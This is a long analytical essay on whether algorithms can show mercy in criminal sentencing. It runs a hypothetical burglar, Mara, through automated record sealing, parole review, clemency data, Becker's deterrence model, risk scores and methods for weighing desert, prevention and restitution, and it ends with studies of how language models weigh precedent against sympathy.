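The third premise is easier to attack, because a program's regular behaviour might be no more than a habit. If a judge has spared every carer for twenty years, the next carer can hope for leniency but not demand it. However, a judge's habit is her own, whereas a court that installs a program adopts the program's condition for leniency as its standard. The court could keep the condition secret so that nobody could cite it, but defendants would then be unable to check the grounds of their own sentences, which was one of Eric Loomis's complaints about COMPAS.

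Kiel Brennan-Marquez made a related argument in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice because it is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. The lack of complete rules is the weaker reason, since programs have learnt to recognise faces from examples even though nobody can fully state the rules for doing so. The greater difficulty is that mercy is undeserved. Even if a program learnt the condition for granting mercy, everyone who met that condition would have a claim to it.

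### Permission without a duty

The court could rewrite the instruction to allow, but not require, the program to give a carer less than six months. Mara would then have no claim to a reduction. But the program would still have to decide whether to reduce each carer's sentence. If it gives three months to every carer with a hardship score above 8, the condition for a reduction has moved from the court's instruction to the program's own rule, and those carers can claim the reduction.

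Perry's draft distinguishes two kinds of discretion. An official has first-order discretion if she may choose between several decisions, and second-order discretion if she may also choose which reasons to consider. Sentencing judges usually have only the first kind, because the law tells them which factors count. A president deciding on a pardon has both. Rewriting the instruction gives the program something like first-order discretion. The second-order discretion belongs to the programmer, who has to decide, before Mara commits the burglary, what goes into the hardship score.

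### A random draw

A program could instead halve the sentence of one carer in ten, chosen at random. Mara could not complain if she was not chosen, but she would still have a claim to her one-in-ten chance, which is worth an average reduction of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 months. If a clerk left her name out, she could insist on a new draw.

The draw also doesn't depend on anything about her. Duff says that mercy is neither arbitrary nor whimsical, because the judge has a good reason to spare this particular person. The draw would be just as likely to pick a carer who neglects the child as one who has given up everything for him. With ten carers, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of ten) that it would pick nobody, however terrible their circumstances.

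### Dagan and Baron's two kinds of algorithm

In *The Compassionate Computer*, Dagan and Baron (2023) make what they call a preliminary attempt to bring mercy into sentencing by algorithm. They distinguish two concepts of mercy and match each to a kind of algorithm.

What they call justice mercy can belong in a deductive algorithm, in which people write down the relevant factors and the program applies them. Bagaric and Wolf want a program of this kind to determine sentences. Dagan and Baron set the condition that the mercy must reduce to a calculation about proportionality, and they mention unusually harsh suffering as an example. A simple version would be

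sentence = deserved months / h

where h is how hard prison is for this person compared with most people. If h is 2 for Mara, her six months become three. If it is 1.2, they become five.

Somebody has to estimate h, and Mara has a reason to exaggerate it. But the rule is easy to write, and it does not matter that everyone who meets its conditions has a claim to a shorter sentence. If three months are as hard on Mara as six are on other people, she should have that claim. Murphy would say that Dagan and Baron have automated a part of justice and called it mercy. He would probably be right that mercy is the wrong name, but that would not make Mara's sentence any worse.

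Pure mercy departs from justice and is unpredictable, so Dagan and Baron assign it mainly to inductive algorithms, which learn from past decisions. They think these algorithms can work, at least to some extent, even for theories that allow a merciful judge to treat people unequally.

Suppose 100 carers each deserved six months. Judges gave 90 of them six months and, out of mercy, gave the other ten three months, but nothing in the files distinguishes the ten. What a program learns from these cases depends on how it scores its errors.

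| How the program learns | What it gives the next carer |
|---|---|
| It minimises the average squared error | 5.7 months |
| It minimises the average error | 6 months |
| It copies how often judges gave each sentence | 3 months with a probability of 0.1, otherwise 6 |

The first program takes about nine days off every sentence, which no judge in the example ever did. The second never reduces a sentence. The third uses the random draw again.

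If something in the files does distinguish the ten, the program can find it. If all ten had a seriously ill child, for example, the program will give three months to the next carer with a seriously ill child, so it has a condition after all. Dagan and Baron could reply that the pattern may involve hundreds of details, so nobody could state it as a rule. That is plausible, especially for a language model that reads whole files. But Mara's lawyer could run her file through the program and show the court the result without stating the rule.

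Sentencing records are also a poor source of examples of mercy. A three-month sentence might reflect mercy, equity, a plea bargain or a rushed decision, and there is no way to tell which from its length. Judges who write down their reasons have a motive to present mercy as justice, because an appeal court is more likely to accept a sentence justified that way.

### Imitation and being moved by a reason

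If a program could perfectly predict which defendants' punishments a merciful judge would reduce, and by how much, the remaining objection would be that it imitates mercy without being moved by a reason for it.

To test whether someone was merciful to you, Markosian suggests imagining that the person has to persuade you of it after taking a truth serum. A judge might tell Mara, "I could have given you six months, but I chose three because I felt for you." If the court had used the program, the program's operators could truthfully tell her only that her file resembled those of people whom judges had spared. She would be glad of the shorter sentence but would have no reason to think anyone had been merciful to her.

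Anselm held that God is compassionate without feeling any emotion, because people feel the effect of his compassion. Mara would feel the effect of the program's decision too, but Anselm also thought that God spares people out of his goodness, and the program has no goodness. Perry does not require compassion either, but he does require a real change of mind and an intention to spare the person harm. A programmer could make the program print "six months" and then replace it with "three", but only the next line of code would have caused the change.

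The objection applies to anyone who thinks part of mercy's value to Mara is that a person with power over her looked at her life and decided to let her go. For someone who cares only about how long people spend in prison, a good imitation of mercy is as useful as the original and may be more consistent.

### Referring the case to a person

Finally, the program could calculate the deserved sentence and leave any mercy to a person. Walker (1995), in *The Quiddity of Mercy*, described mercy as "benign interference" when a system's programming has unacceptable effects in special cases. He was writing about criminal justice in general, but his description fits a sentencing program even better.

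A rule could avoid the argument about claims by entitling every defendant to have someone consider her case, without entitling any of them to leniency. That person can practise what Menashe calls mercy in the weak sense, the effort to see the proceedings through the defendant's eyes, whether or not they then reduce the sentence. A language model could help by extracting Mara's life story from a long file, as long as the judge also met her.

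If the program sends that person only cases that resemble those in which judges have shown mercy before, it will miss the defendant whose misfortune is unlike anybody else's, who may need mercy most. If it attaches a prediction, such as a 70 per cent chance that a judge would be lenient, a busy judge may follow it, and the court would again be imitating past decisions. Letting any defendant ask for mercy would be slower but safer.

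Referral also makes people depend on an official's goodwill, which rules were meant to prevent. Perry points out that people who depend on a pardon have to humble themselves and beg, which suits lords and serfs better than a modern state and its citizens. Mara can argue with a rule about carers and appeal if the court misapplies it, but she can do very little if the official who hears her plea dislikes her.

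## Leniency by general rule

A right to ask for leniency helps only the people who use it. When American states let people apply to have old criminal records sealed, hardly any of those who qualified got theirs sealed. Some states therefore no longer require an application. They set written criteria, and a computer program finds the people who meet them and seals their records.

### Clearing criminal records

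Suppose Mara had never broken into Tom's flat and only wanted to keep employers from seeing her old theft conviction. Before Pennsylvania automated the process, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania Becomes First State to Use Automated System to Expunge Criminal Records* (2019), she would have had to send the district attorney a petition full of docket numbers, with or without a lawyer's help. If nobody objected, a court would hold a hearing, and if the judge agreed, a clerk would type the change into the court's system.

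Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, studied a process of this kind in Michigan. Only 6.5 per cent of the people who qualified had cleared their records within five years. Those who did rarely committed new crimes, and within a year their wages were over 22 per cent above their earlier trend, mostly because people without steady work found it. But these people were determined enough to apply, so people whose records a program clears automatically may not do as well.

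Pennsylvania passed its Clean Slate Act in June 2018 and became the first state to automate the process. Community Legal Services of Philadelphia's *Get Ready, Get Set* (2019) says the aim was to close the "second chance gap" between those who qualify and those who benefit. The process has four steps:

1. *The rule.* A record qualifies if the charge did not lead to a conviction. So does a conviction for a petty offence or an eligible non-violent misdemeanour, if it is more than ten years old and the person has done everything the court ordered. TribLive's *Pennsylvania begins sealing criminal files under 'clean slate' law* adds that a felony in someone's history rules her out, as do two first-degree or four second-degree misdemeanours.
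2. *The search.* The courts run a query every month to find cases that qualify.
3. *The match.* The state police check the results, as Allegheny County explains in its guide to the law.
4. *The order.* The county's court orders the sealing. The public can no longer see the record, but police, prosecutors and courts can.

Court staff built the program in about nine months, according to TribLive. The Administrative Office of Pennsylvania Courts' *Over 34 million cases sealed from public view* (2020) reports that more than 34 million cases and nearly 47 million offences were sealed between 28 June 2019 and 5 May 2020. A system of petitions and hearings could not have sealed nearly as many in that time.

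The announcement gives no error rate. The program can seal a record that should stay public or miss one it should seal, and a mistake in one case in a thousand would affect 34,000 cases. Matching is a likely source of mistakes, because the program has to connect all of a person's cases to check whether any is a felony. If one county spelled Mara's name "Marah", the program might treat her as two people. Someone whose record it missed might not find out until an employer turned her down.

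A rule can also exclude people for no good reason. Law360's *How Pa. Is Setting The Pace On Clean Slate Reform* reports that Pennsylvania's law, as first enacted, excluded anyone who still owed fines or court fees. A program can easily check whether a balance is zero, but the check favours people with money. California's planned scheme covered only records created after the law took effect.

In her actual story, Mara burgled a home, which is a felony in Pennsylvania. The program would leave the burglary on her public record and would no longer seal the old theft. She could repay Tom in full, win his forgiveness and work honestly for thirty years without changing the result, because eligibility doesn't depend on any of these things.

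### Searching for parole decisions to reconsider

Record clearing is easy to automate because court databases already hold most of what the rule needs. Parole criteria are much vaguer. California's parole board decides whether to release people serving life sentences once they have served enough time to be eligible. Under state law, the board must normally release them unless they pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. But its regulations list fifteen factors to consider, including whether the crime showed "an exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering".

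Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *The Recon Approach*, would leave every parole decision to people and use machine learning afterwards to find the ones that deserve a second look. (Kristen Bell, the legal scholar in the group, did not write *Uncompromising Mercy*.) Mistaken denials especially need such a check. The governor's staff review every decision to release someone but only a few of the denials, and a person denied parole usually waits three to fifteen years for another hearing.

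In the first stage, which the group calls reconnaissance, a program reads the transcripts and fills in about fifty facts for each hearing, such as the crime, the years served and the date of the last breach of prison rules. Statistical analysis then shows which facts correlate with release. In the second stage, reconsideration, a program compares each hearing with the most similar ones and flags any with an unusual outcome. Suppose the board releases 90 per cent of candidates who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 rehabilitation programmes and kept the rules for five years. The program would flag the 10 per cent whom the board turned down. Officials or appeal lawyers would then read those files and might well conclude that the board was right.

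Bell and colleagues insist on both stages. If the board were harsher on Black candidates, a program that only flagged unusual outcomes would miss a Black candidate's denial because it would look normal. Once the first stage had exposed the pattern, the program could instead flag Black candidates who would probably have been released if they had not been Black.

The program can use only the facts it has been programmed to extract. It also learns from which of its flags lead to a changed decision, so it will come to give more weight to factors that matter in many cases than to those that matter in very few. To address these problems, the group proposes to consult widely about which facts to include, publish the list along with the rejected suggestions, and compare the program's choices with a random selection.

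The random selection also lets reviewers estimate how many mistakes the program misses. Suppose the board denies parole to 4,000 people, and reviewers reverse 12 of 100 flagged denials but only 3 of 100 random ones. The program finds mistakes at four times the rate of random selection. But if 3 per cent of all denials are mistakes, there are about 120, and reviewing only the 100 flagged cases would leave about 108 wrongly denied people in prison.

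In *Project Recon*, Hong (2023) carried out the first stage on 34,993 hearings held between 2007 and 2019, involving 15,747 candidates. Researchers recorded 55 facts by hand for 688 of the hearings, and programs could reliably extract 18 of those facts from the other hearings. Among candidates with similar cases, the outcome still varied with who presided, whether the candidate had a private lawyer and whether a prosecutor attended. Hong left the second stage for future work.

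An earlier study by Kristen Bell covered 426 parole hearings for people who committed their crimes when young. According to *Study finds parole 'a roll of the dice'* (2019), the board consistently turned down candidates who had done no rehabilitation and had recently broken prison rules. Its decisions about candidates with good records were inconsistent, and race, a private lawyer and opposition from the victim's family all affected the odds of parole.

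The parole board disputes claims of bias. Its executive officer, Jennifer Shaffer, told CapRadio that at least two people have to agree at every hearing. A reader's comment on WitnessLA, a news site, quotes a state committee's figures for 2019–20, when the board released 36 per cent of white candidates and 34 per cent of Black ones. This small gap doesn't establish whether the board is biased, because the rates aren't adjusted for the strength of each candidate's case. The finding about lawyers is also open to doubt, since private lawyers may take on stronger candidates. The differences between commissioners are harder to explain this way, because candidates do not choose who hears them.

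A search for unusual decisions can also single out acts of mercy. Suppose a judge gives Mara three months and forty similar burglars get six. A program that looked for unusual sentences in both directions would flag hers. Bell and colleagues use denials as their example, but a prosecutor could run the same search for lenient decisions, and the results would include every act of mercy that departed from the usual pattern.

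In 2021 the group's main technical obstacle was transcript length. Most language models could read only 500 to 1,000 words at once, and a transcript ran to 10,000 or more. Newer models can read a whole transcript. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, uses one for a related task. Her platform, Redo.io, searches 95,000 California prison records for racial disparities that prisoners can cite when they challenge their convictions. Standard statistical tests produce the numbers, and the language model explains them and their limits. Komarla finds the model a useful assistant, but she used a language model to grade its work against that of statisticians.

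### Clemency case by case

Clemency is the traditional way to correct a sentence after the courts have finished. A pardon forgives a conviction, and a commutation shortens a sentence. For federal crimes, the Constitution gives both powers to the president alone. Applications normally go through the Justice Department's Office of the Pardon Attorney, but the president is free to ignore its advice. In the states, the power belongs to governors, boards or both. Since 1997, a prisoner serving life in Pennsylvania has needed a unanimous vote from the board before the governor can shorten the sentence.

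*When Mercy Discriminates*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, collects evidence about who receives clemency. A study of 39 states found that non-white applicants were far less likely to succeed. When Governor Haley Barbour of Mississippi granted clemency to 221 people, 31 per cent of them were Black, compared with 64.9 per cent of the state's prisoners. President George W. Bush pardoned 189 people, all but 13 of them white. In Donald Trump's first term, 18 per cent of recipients were Black, compared with 38 per cent of federal prisoners.

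Comparisons with the prison population are rough, because they don't account for who applied, and many people who seek pardons left prison long ago. The study of 39 states is better evidence because it looks at applicants. The pattern does not hold everywhere. In death penalty cases since 1972, studies have not found that white prisoners are more likely to receive clemency, and some have found that they are less likely to.

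Some of the racial gap in pardons may come from criteria that sound reasonable. A RAND study of pardons from 2001 to 2012 found that the gap might reflect factors linked to race, including steady employment, charitable activity, a lawyer's help and a probation officer's recommendation. An official could apply these criteria without prejudice and still pardon mostly people with money.

The essay argues that American legislatures tried to remove the discretion with mandatory minimum sentences and failed. The discretion moved to prosecutors, and the odds that they would bring a charge carrying a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

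The essay recommends broad categories instead. President Obama's clemency initiative gave priority to people who had served at least ten years and would get a shorter sentence under current law, and volunteer lawyers helped them apply. Of those who received clemency, 70.9 per cent were Black, 19.1 per cent white and 8.7 per cent Hispanic. The essay says this came closer to the make-up of the prison population, but the Black share of recipients was almost as far above the prison population's 38 per cent as it had been below it under Bush. A better explanation for the high share is that most recipients had been sentenced for crack cocaine, and Black people made up the great majority of those convicted of federal crack offences. The figures therefore reflect whom the category covered and can't show whether officials treated people within it alike.

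Under federal compassionate release, a prisoner can ask a judge for early release on listed grounds, such as serious illness, old age with failing health, or being the only person available to care for a child. A 2022 report found that success rates varied by only 2.2 per cent between racial groups. But judges in one region granted 47.5 per cent of requests, while those in another granted 13.7 per cent. If Mara were in federal prison and asked to go home to her brother, her chances could depend heavily on where she had been sentenced.

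Clemency has also become more controversial. In December 2024 President Biden commuted 37 of the 40 federal death sentences, and in January 2025 President Trump granted clemency to roughly 1,500 people charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Both presidents chose a category of people and granted clemency widely within it, so a general rule does not guarantee that the category was chosen impartially.

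In *American Mercy*, Osler (2026) calls both administrations' clemency grants "norm-busting" and understands why many people now want to limit or abolish the power. He would keep it but rebuild the process, because clemency can soften harsh laws, help reconcile a divided nation and give prisoners hope of redemption. This is a good argument against abolition, since a law that turns out too harsh may leave people in prison for decades if the legislature never revisits it.

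### Reach against attention

Rules seem to help more people than individual judgment does, and the advantage of individual judgment in unusual cases is smaller than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people meet the conditions for clearing a record, and another 20 fall just outside them but have stories that would persuade any judge. A program that overlooks 2 per cent of the people who qualify clears 980 records and helps none of the 20. If people have to petition instead, and judges are free to help anyone, Michigan's rate of 6.5 per cent means that 65 of the 1,000 and about one of the 20 succeed.

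Most of the 20 get no leniency under either system, because a judge can't show mercy in a case she never hears about. Using both systems is better than choosing one, and Pennsylvania kept petitions alongside its program. If the program handles the routine cases, lawyers and judges have more time to look for the others. This works less well when the rule itself is at fault, since officials may assume that anyone the program left out didn't deserve help.

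### Mercy or a legal right

Much of what Pennsylvania's program grants is not mercy, because mercy spares people punishment they deserve. People who were never convicted do not deserve any. A retributivist could also argue that a woman who finished her sentence ten years ago deserves no more punishment, if the sentence was sufficient and her record has since cost her years of work. Sealing also differs from mercy in that anyone who meets the conditions can demand it as a right.

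The legislators who passed the law may still have been merciful. They could have left the records public, and some of them probably voted out of concern for the people affected. Others may only have wanted to fill jobs or save the courts work. Any mercy happened when they voted, and the monthly query only carries out the law.

Obama's criteria worked differently, because meeting them gave a prisoner priority but no right to a commutation. The president could still refuse, which left room for mercy and also for the unequal treatment that the criteria were supposed to reduce.

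*Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution*, another essay in the *Texas Law Review*, proposes a law that would require judges to consider mercy but not to grant it. The judge would first decide what the offender deserved, then hear evidence for mercy, such as remorse or a child's terminal illness, and explain any reduction in writing. The law could list some grounds for mercy but not all of them, because the same fact may favour mercy in one case and not in another. An offender could appeal if the judge refused to consider mercy at all.

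According to the essay, these written decisions would ideally grow into a "common law of mercy". But a published decision that spared Mara for her brother's sake would give the next carer a claim to the same treatment, much as a written rule does.

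## Combining several aims in one decision

A judge who wants to spare Mara for her brother's sake also has to consider future burglaries, what she deserves and the $900 she owes Tom. Preventing burglaries is the easiest of these aims to write as an objective, because people can count crimes and estimate what they cost.

### Becker's model of deterrence

The standard model comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, adds up what a society loses through crime and looks for the policy that makes the total smallest:

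loss = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

- O is the number of offences, which falls when p or f rises.
- p is the probability that an offence leads to a conviction.
- f is what the punishment costs the offender, in money.
- D is the harm that offences do, minus what offenders gain from them.
- C is the cost of police and courts.
- b converts the offender's cost into society's. It is about 0 for a fine, because somebody else receives the money, and above 1 for prison, because taxpayers also pay for the guards.

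Suppose Mara's town has 1,000 burglaries a year, a fifth of them lead to a conviction, and each convicted burglar gets six months. The expected penalty for a burglary is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months. The town could cut its police force until only one burglary in twenty led to a conviction, and raise the sentence to 24 months. The expected penalty would still be 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months. If burglars care only about this figure, the town will have as many burglaries as before. Its prisons will also be as full, since 200 people serving 6 months and 50 people serving 24 both come to 1,200 months. Only the police bill changes, so the second policy is better under the model, even though Mara would serve four times what she deserves if she were one of the 50.

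Becker has reasons not to push this to the extreme. Data on several major crimes suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, so halving the chance and doubling the penalty would increase crime. Juries may refuse to convict if sentences are very harsh. People may also dislike the inequality between burglars who are punished and those who get away with it, and Becker considers adding a term for this. One measure of this inequality, √((1 − p)/p), would rise from 2 to about 4.4 in Mara's town. Convicting every burglar and giving each one 24 months would reduce that measure to zero, but they would all still get four times what they deserve.

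The model also implies lighter penalties for people who are hard to deter, since punishing them costs as much and prevents less crime. Becker thinks this group probably includes the young. A retributivist might also give Mara a shorter sentence because she is 22, but only if her age made her less to blame.

### Sentencing by predicted risk

A court that uses prison to keep people from offending gives longer sentences to those who are more likely to offend again.

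Virginia was the first American state to use a risk score in sentencing. *Assessing Risk* explains that the state abolished parole in 1994 and needed to keep some nonviolent offenders out of prison to make room for violent ones, who would now serve longer. According to *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020), the score was meant to divert the 25 per cent of offenders with the lowest risk. In 1999 Virginia developed a second score, for sex offenders, which allowed courts to increase the sentences of high-risk offenders up to threefold. Two men who committed the same offence could therefore get two years and six years, with the extra four imposed for what the second man might do.

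Age causes a less obvious conflict. Young people reoffend more often, so nearly every risk score rates them as higher risk, whereas courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that Virginia's judges often ignored the high scores of young defendants. The nonviolent score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, with defendants under 23 most affected. Mara's age counts in her favour in Becker's model but against her in a risk score, although both aim only to prevent crime.

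This helps to explain why the score achieved so little. Low-risk offenders got shorter sentences and high-risk offenders got longer ones, but the total amount of incarceration for nonviolent crimes did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In an earlier simulation of bail decisions, an algorithm cut crime by up to 24 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac think such simulations may count decisions that judges made for other reasons as errors of prediction. In the later published version (2024), they describe the judges' departures from the recommendations as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

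### The Tulane study

Yi-Jen Ho, who teaches management science at Tulane University, also studied Virginia's courts and reached a more favourable conclusion. The university's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that his team examined over 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. Software had scored each offender's risk and recommended alternatives such as probation for those with low scores. The recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. They also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

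When the software recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.71 per cent if the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

The two percentages cannot establish this, because the judges chose whom to jail. Suppose jail has no effect on reoffending, and 300 of 1,000 people with low scores have an addiction that came up in court but is not part of the score. Of those 300, 26 per cent will reoffend, compared with 14 per cent of the other 700. If judges jail the 300, the records will look almost exactly like Ho's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe this as a general problem in comparing judges with algorithms. Judges have information that the software lacks, and they also have aims such as retribution,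 so a decision to jail someone is not simply a prediction that he will reoffend.

Local services could also affect the comparison. *Judging Risk* reports that only 42 per cent of the Virginia offenders who qualified for an alternative sentence received one, and that a large majority of the judges surveyed said they lacked adequate alternatives. A judge with no treatment programme nearby may send a low-risk offender to jail, and the lack of treatment may also make that offender more likely to reoffend.

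Stevenson and Doleac isolated the effect of jail better by comparing people who scored just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation with people just above it. The two groups are almost identical, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, which supports Ho's finding that the software influenced judges. But the same comparison suggested that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years, which contradicts his conclusion about reoffending.

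Ho also found that when the software recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges refused it more often to Black offenders. Compared with similar white offenders, Black offenders were 6 per cent less likely to get probation, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Some of this could reflect facts missing from the data, but other studies found similar patterns. In the Virginia courts that relied most on the score, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations in bail cases widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Albright's study is stronger evidence about cause because it used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others.

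A randomised trial would be better still. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the first one in a real court covered 1,891 bail cases. Judges who saw risk scores followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see the scores.

### Four methods applied to Mara

A court that wants more than prevention needs a way to combine its aims. The next table repeats the invented figures for Mara's four possible sentences and adds what Tom would receive over 18 months if she paid him $50 for each month she was free. The net benefit excludes these payments.

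| Sentence | Net benefit | Months from the deserved six | Paid to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | $900 |
| 3 months | 4 | 3 | $750 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0 | $600 |
| 12 months | 7 | 6 | $300 |

Four methods give these results:

| Method | Mara's sentence |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 and v = 0 | 12 months |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 and v = 1 | 6 months |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 and v = 1 | 3 months |
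| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 and v = 4 | None |
| Strict order, desert first | 6 months |
| Strict order, repair first | None |
| Limiting retributivism, range of 3 to 9 months | 3 months |
| Limiting retributivism, range of 6 to 18 months | 12 months |
| Pyramid | None if she keeps her agreement, up to 6 months if she does not |

The weighted sum is

score = net benefit − w × months from six + v × hundreds of dollars paid to Tom

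Any of the four sentences can score highest, depending on the weights. Setting w at 0.5 and v at 1 makes another $100 for Tom count as much as bringing Mara's sentence two months closer to what she deserves. Tom and Mara might both dispute that, but they would find only the two numbers in the program, not the reasons for them. The weighted sum can also give Mara a longer sentence than she deserves, as the first line shows, unless the court caps her sentence at what she deserves.

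A strict order of priority needs no weights. The program picks the best sentence by the first aim and uses the second only to break ties. If desert comes first and six months is the deserved sentence, the program chooses six months, even if one more day would prevent a murder. Its designers make a moral choice when they order the aims, and another when they decide how precisely to measure the first, because a rougher measure produces more ties for the second aim to break.

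Limiting retributivism, which the legal scholar Norval Morris made well known, holds that nobody can say Mara deserves six months and not seven, but that people can recognise sentences that are clearly too short or too long. Desert therefore sets a range, and other aims determine the sentence within it. *Assessing Risk* describes this as the theory courts have generally adopted when they use risk scores in sentencing. It is a sensible response to uncertainty about desert, but the result depends on where the range begins and ends. Both ranges in the table include six months. If the court uses 3 to 9 months, the most beneficial sentence allowed is three months, but if it uses 6 to 18, the most beneficial is twelve. A judge who wanted the longer sentence could get it by widening the range and then say that the forecast had decided the case.

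Braithwaite, the criminologist who developed the theory of reintegrative shaming, proposes a pyramid of responses. Restorative justice, at the base, comes first and should be enough for most people. Deterrence comes next, and incapacitation is at the top, for the few who respond to neither. Mara would start with the conference and the payments to Tom. If she stopped paying without a good reason, a judge would warn her that she faced prison, and if she still refused, she would serve up to six months.

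Suppose 80 out of 100 burglars like Mara keep their agreements, 12 do so after a warning, and 8 go to prison for six months. Those eight serve 48 months in total, compared with 300 if all 100 had been given three months each. The pyramid also depends less on forecasts, since the court waits to see what Mara does. But a retributivist would complain that only the eight who failed got the sentence that all 100 deserved. Someone also has to decide what counts as failure. A program that moved Mara up a level after two missed payments could send her to prison even if she missed them because her brother was ill. The six-month limit has to come from a theory of desert, because without that theory the court could keep escalating the punishment for years over a stolen laptop and watch.

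### Desert for punishment, prediction for policy

Principles that guide different decisions can also be ranked. Sabera (2025), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, proposes that negative retributivism should guide punishment and policing, while consequentialism that respects individual rights should guide long-term policies against crime, such as education and reducing poverty. In Sabera's proposal, the first principle takes precedence.

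Sabera's argument rests on a right to be treated as an individual. To respect that right, a court has to treat Mara's past choices as her own and accept that she can reflect on her impulses and control them. A longer sentence based on a risk score punishes her for a burglary she has not committed and assumes that she will not stop herself. Sabera would therefore keep algorithmic predictions out of sentencing and policing, but let governments use algorithms to look for the causes of crime. For example, if burglaries are concentrated in buildings with broken front doors, the town can repair the doors without lengthening anyone's sentence.

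Becker's model would still be useful under these rules. If desert limits a burglar's sentence to six months, the town must convict 200 burglars a year instead of 50 to keep the expected penalty at 1.2 months. According to Becker, American police and courts spent about $2,000 per person arrested for a major felony in 1965. If each of the 150 extra convictions costs that much, the limit costs the town $300,000 a year. A legislature could use that figure to decide whether to spend the money or accept more burglaries.

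Negative retributivism may not rule out every prediction at sentencing. Sabera accepts that it leaves room for forward-looking reasons, so a forecast could still reduce Mara's sentence from six months to three. The limit on punishment would allow this, but ordinal proportionality would count against it if Ines still got six months.

Preventive detention is another difficulty. Sabera allows it in rare cases where someone's own actions show that he threatens grave harm, because posing such a threat "can be seen as a form of desert". This reasoning fits a man who has bought weapons and planned a robbery, though the law can often convict him of an offence already. It fits less well for someone who knows he has a dangerous infection but goes out because he needs food. His actions threaten others, but it would be odd to say he deserves to be locked up.

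Sabera does not make an exception even for a convicted person with a high risk of inciting genocide. That is consistent, but many people who give priority to desert would want an exception there. They would have to say how much harm justifies one, which amounts to weighing desert against harm.

### Whether the aims share a unit

Becker says his measure of loss includes vengeance, compensation and rehabilitation as special cases. It can include them all because he converts everything into money. He prices a prison term at the offender's lost earnings plus the value she places on her lost freedom. Leaving freedom aside, six months in prison cost Mara $10,200, because she earns $1,700 a month. A burglar who earns $6,800 a month loses that much in six weeks. A program that gave both of them the same punishment in dollars would release him four and a half months before her.

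A programmer might avoid converting the aims to money by rescaling each one from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then adding the three results with equal weights. With this method, an option the court would never impose can change the ranking of the others. Among Mara's four sentences, six months scores highest with 1.93, ahead of three months with 1.82. Suppose somebody adds a 24-month sentence, with a net benefit of 2 and nothing for Tom within the 18 months. It comes last, but it is so far from what Mara deserves that it stretches the scale for desert and shrinks the difference between three months and six on that scale. Three months now wins, by 2.24 to 2.10.

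There may be no correct exchange rate between the aims. A judge might be unable to say whether six months in prison or a conference with full repayment is the better response to the burglary. Suppose Mara then offers Tom another $50. If the two responses had been equally good, the extra $50 would make the conference better, but the judge may still be unable to say which is better. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that two options can be unequal even though neither is better than the other. A single score for each option can't represent that judgment, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

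A defender of scores can reply that the judge has to choose anyway, and that if her choices are consistent enough, somebody may be able to work out weights that reproduce them. Those weights would describe her choices without showing that they were right. If neither response was better, she could choose the other one next time without making a mistake.

Mercy is the hardest aim to include. If a judge takes three months off Mara's sentence, the table already records those months as a departure from what she deserves. If the program also counted them as a gain in mercy, it would tend to shorten everyone's sentence, and a reduction caused by a clerk's typing error would count as much as one a judge made out of compassion.

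If the aims have no common unit, a program can still discard any sentence that is worse than another on every measure. The 24-month sentence does worse than the six-month one on all three measures, so the program can remove it without using weights. It cannot remove any of the other four, because each beats every other on at least one measure. But it can show the judge what each choice involves. Moving from three months to six brings Mara's sentence three months closer to what she deserves, loses one unit of net benefit and delays $150 of Tom's money. The judge then has to decide whether that is worth it, and she can consider reasons for mercy that are not in the table.

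## How language models weigh rules against sympathy

A judge who feels sorry for Mara can give her a lighter sentence than the rules recommend. Researchers have tested whether language models do anything similar, mostly by giving them cases where the law favours one side and sympathy may favour the other.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges and a group of students. Everyone decided the same appeal, adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent, meaning earlier decisions in similar cases.

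OpenAI's GPT-4o decided according to precedent, regardless of how the defendant was portrayed, as the students had. The federal judges had responded to the portrayal and much less to precedent. But only about eight of the 31 judges can have read each of the four versions, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, describes the influence of sympathy as "at the margins".

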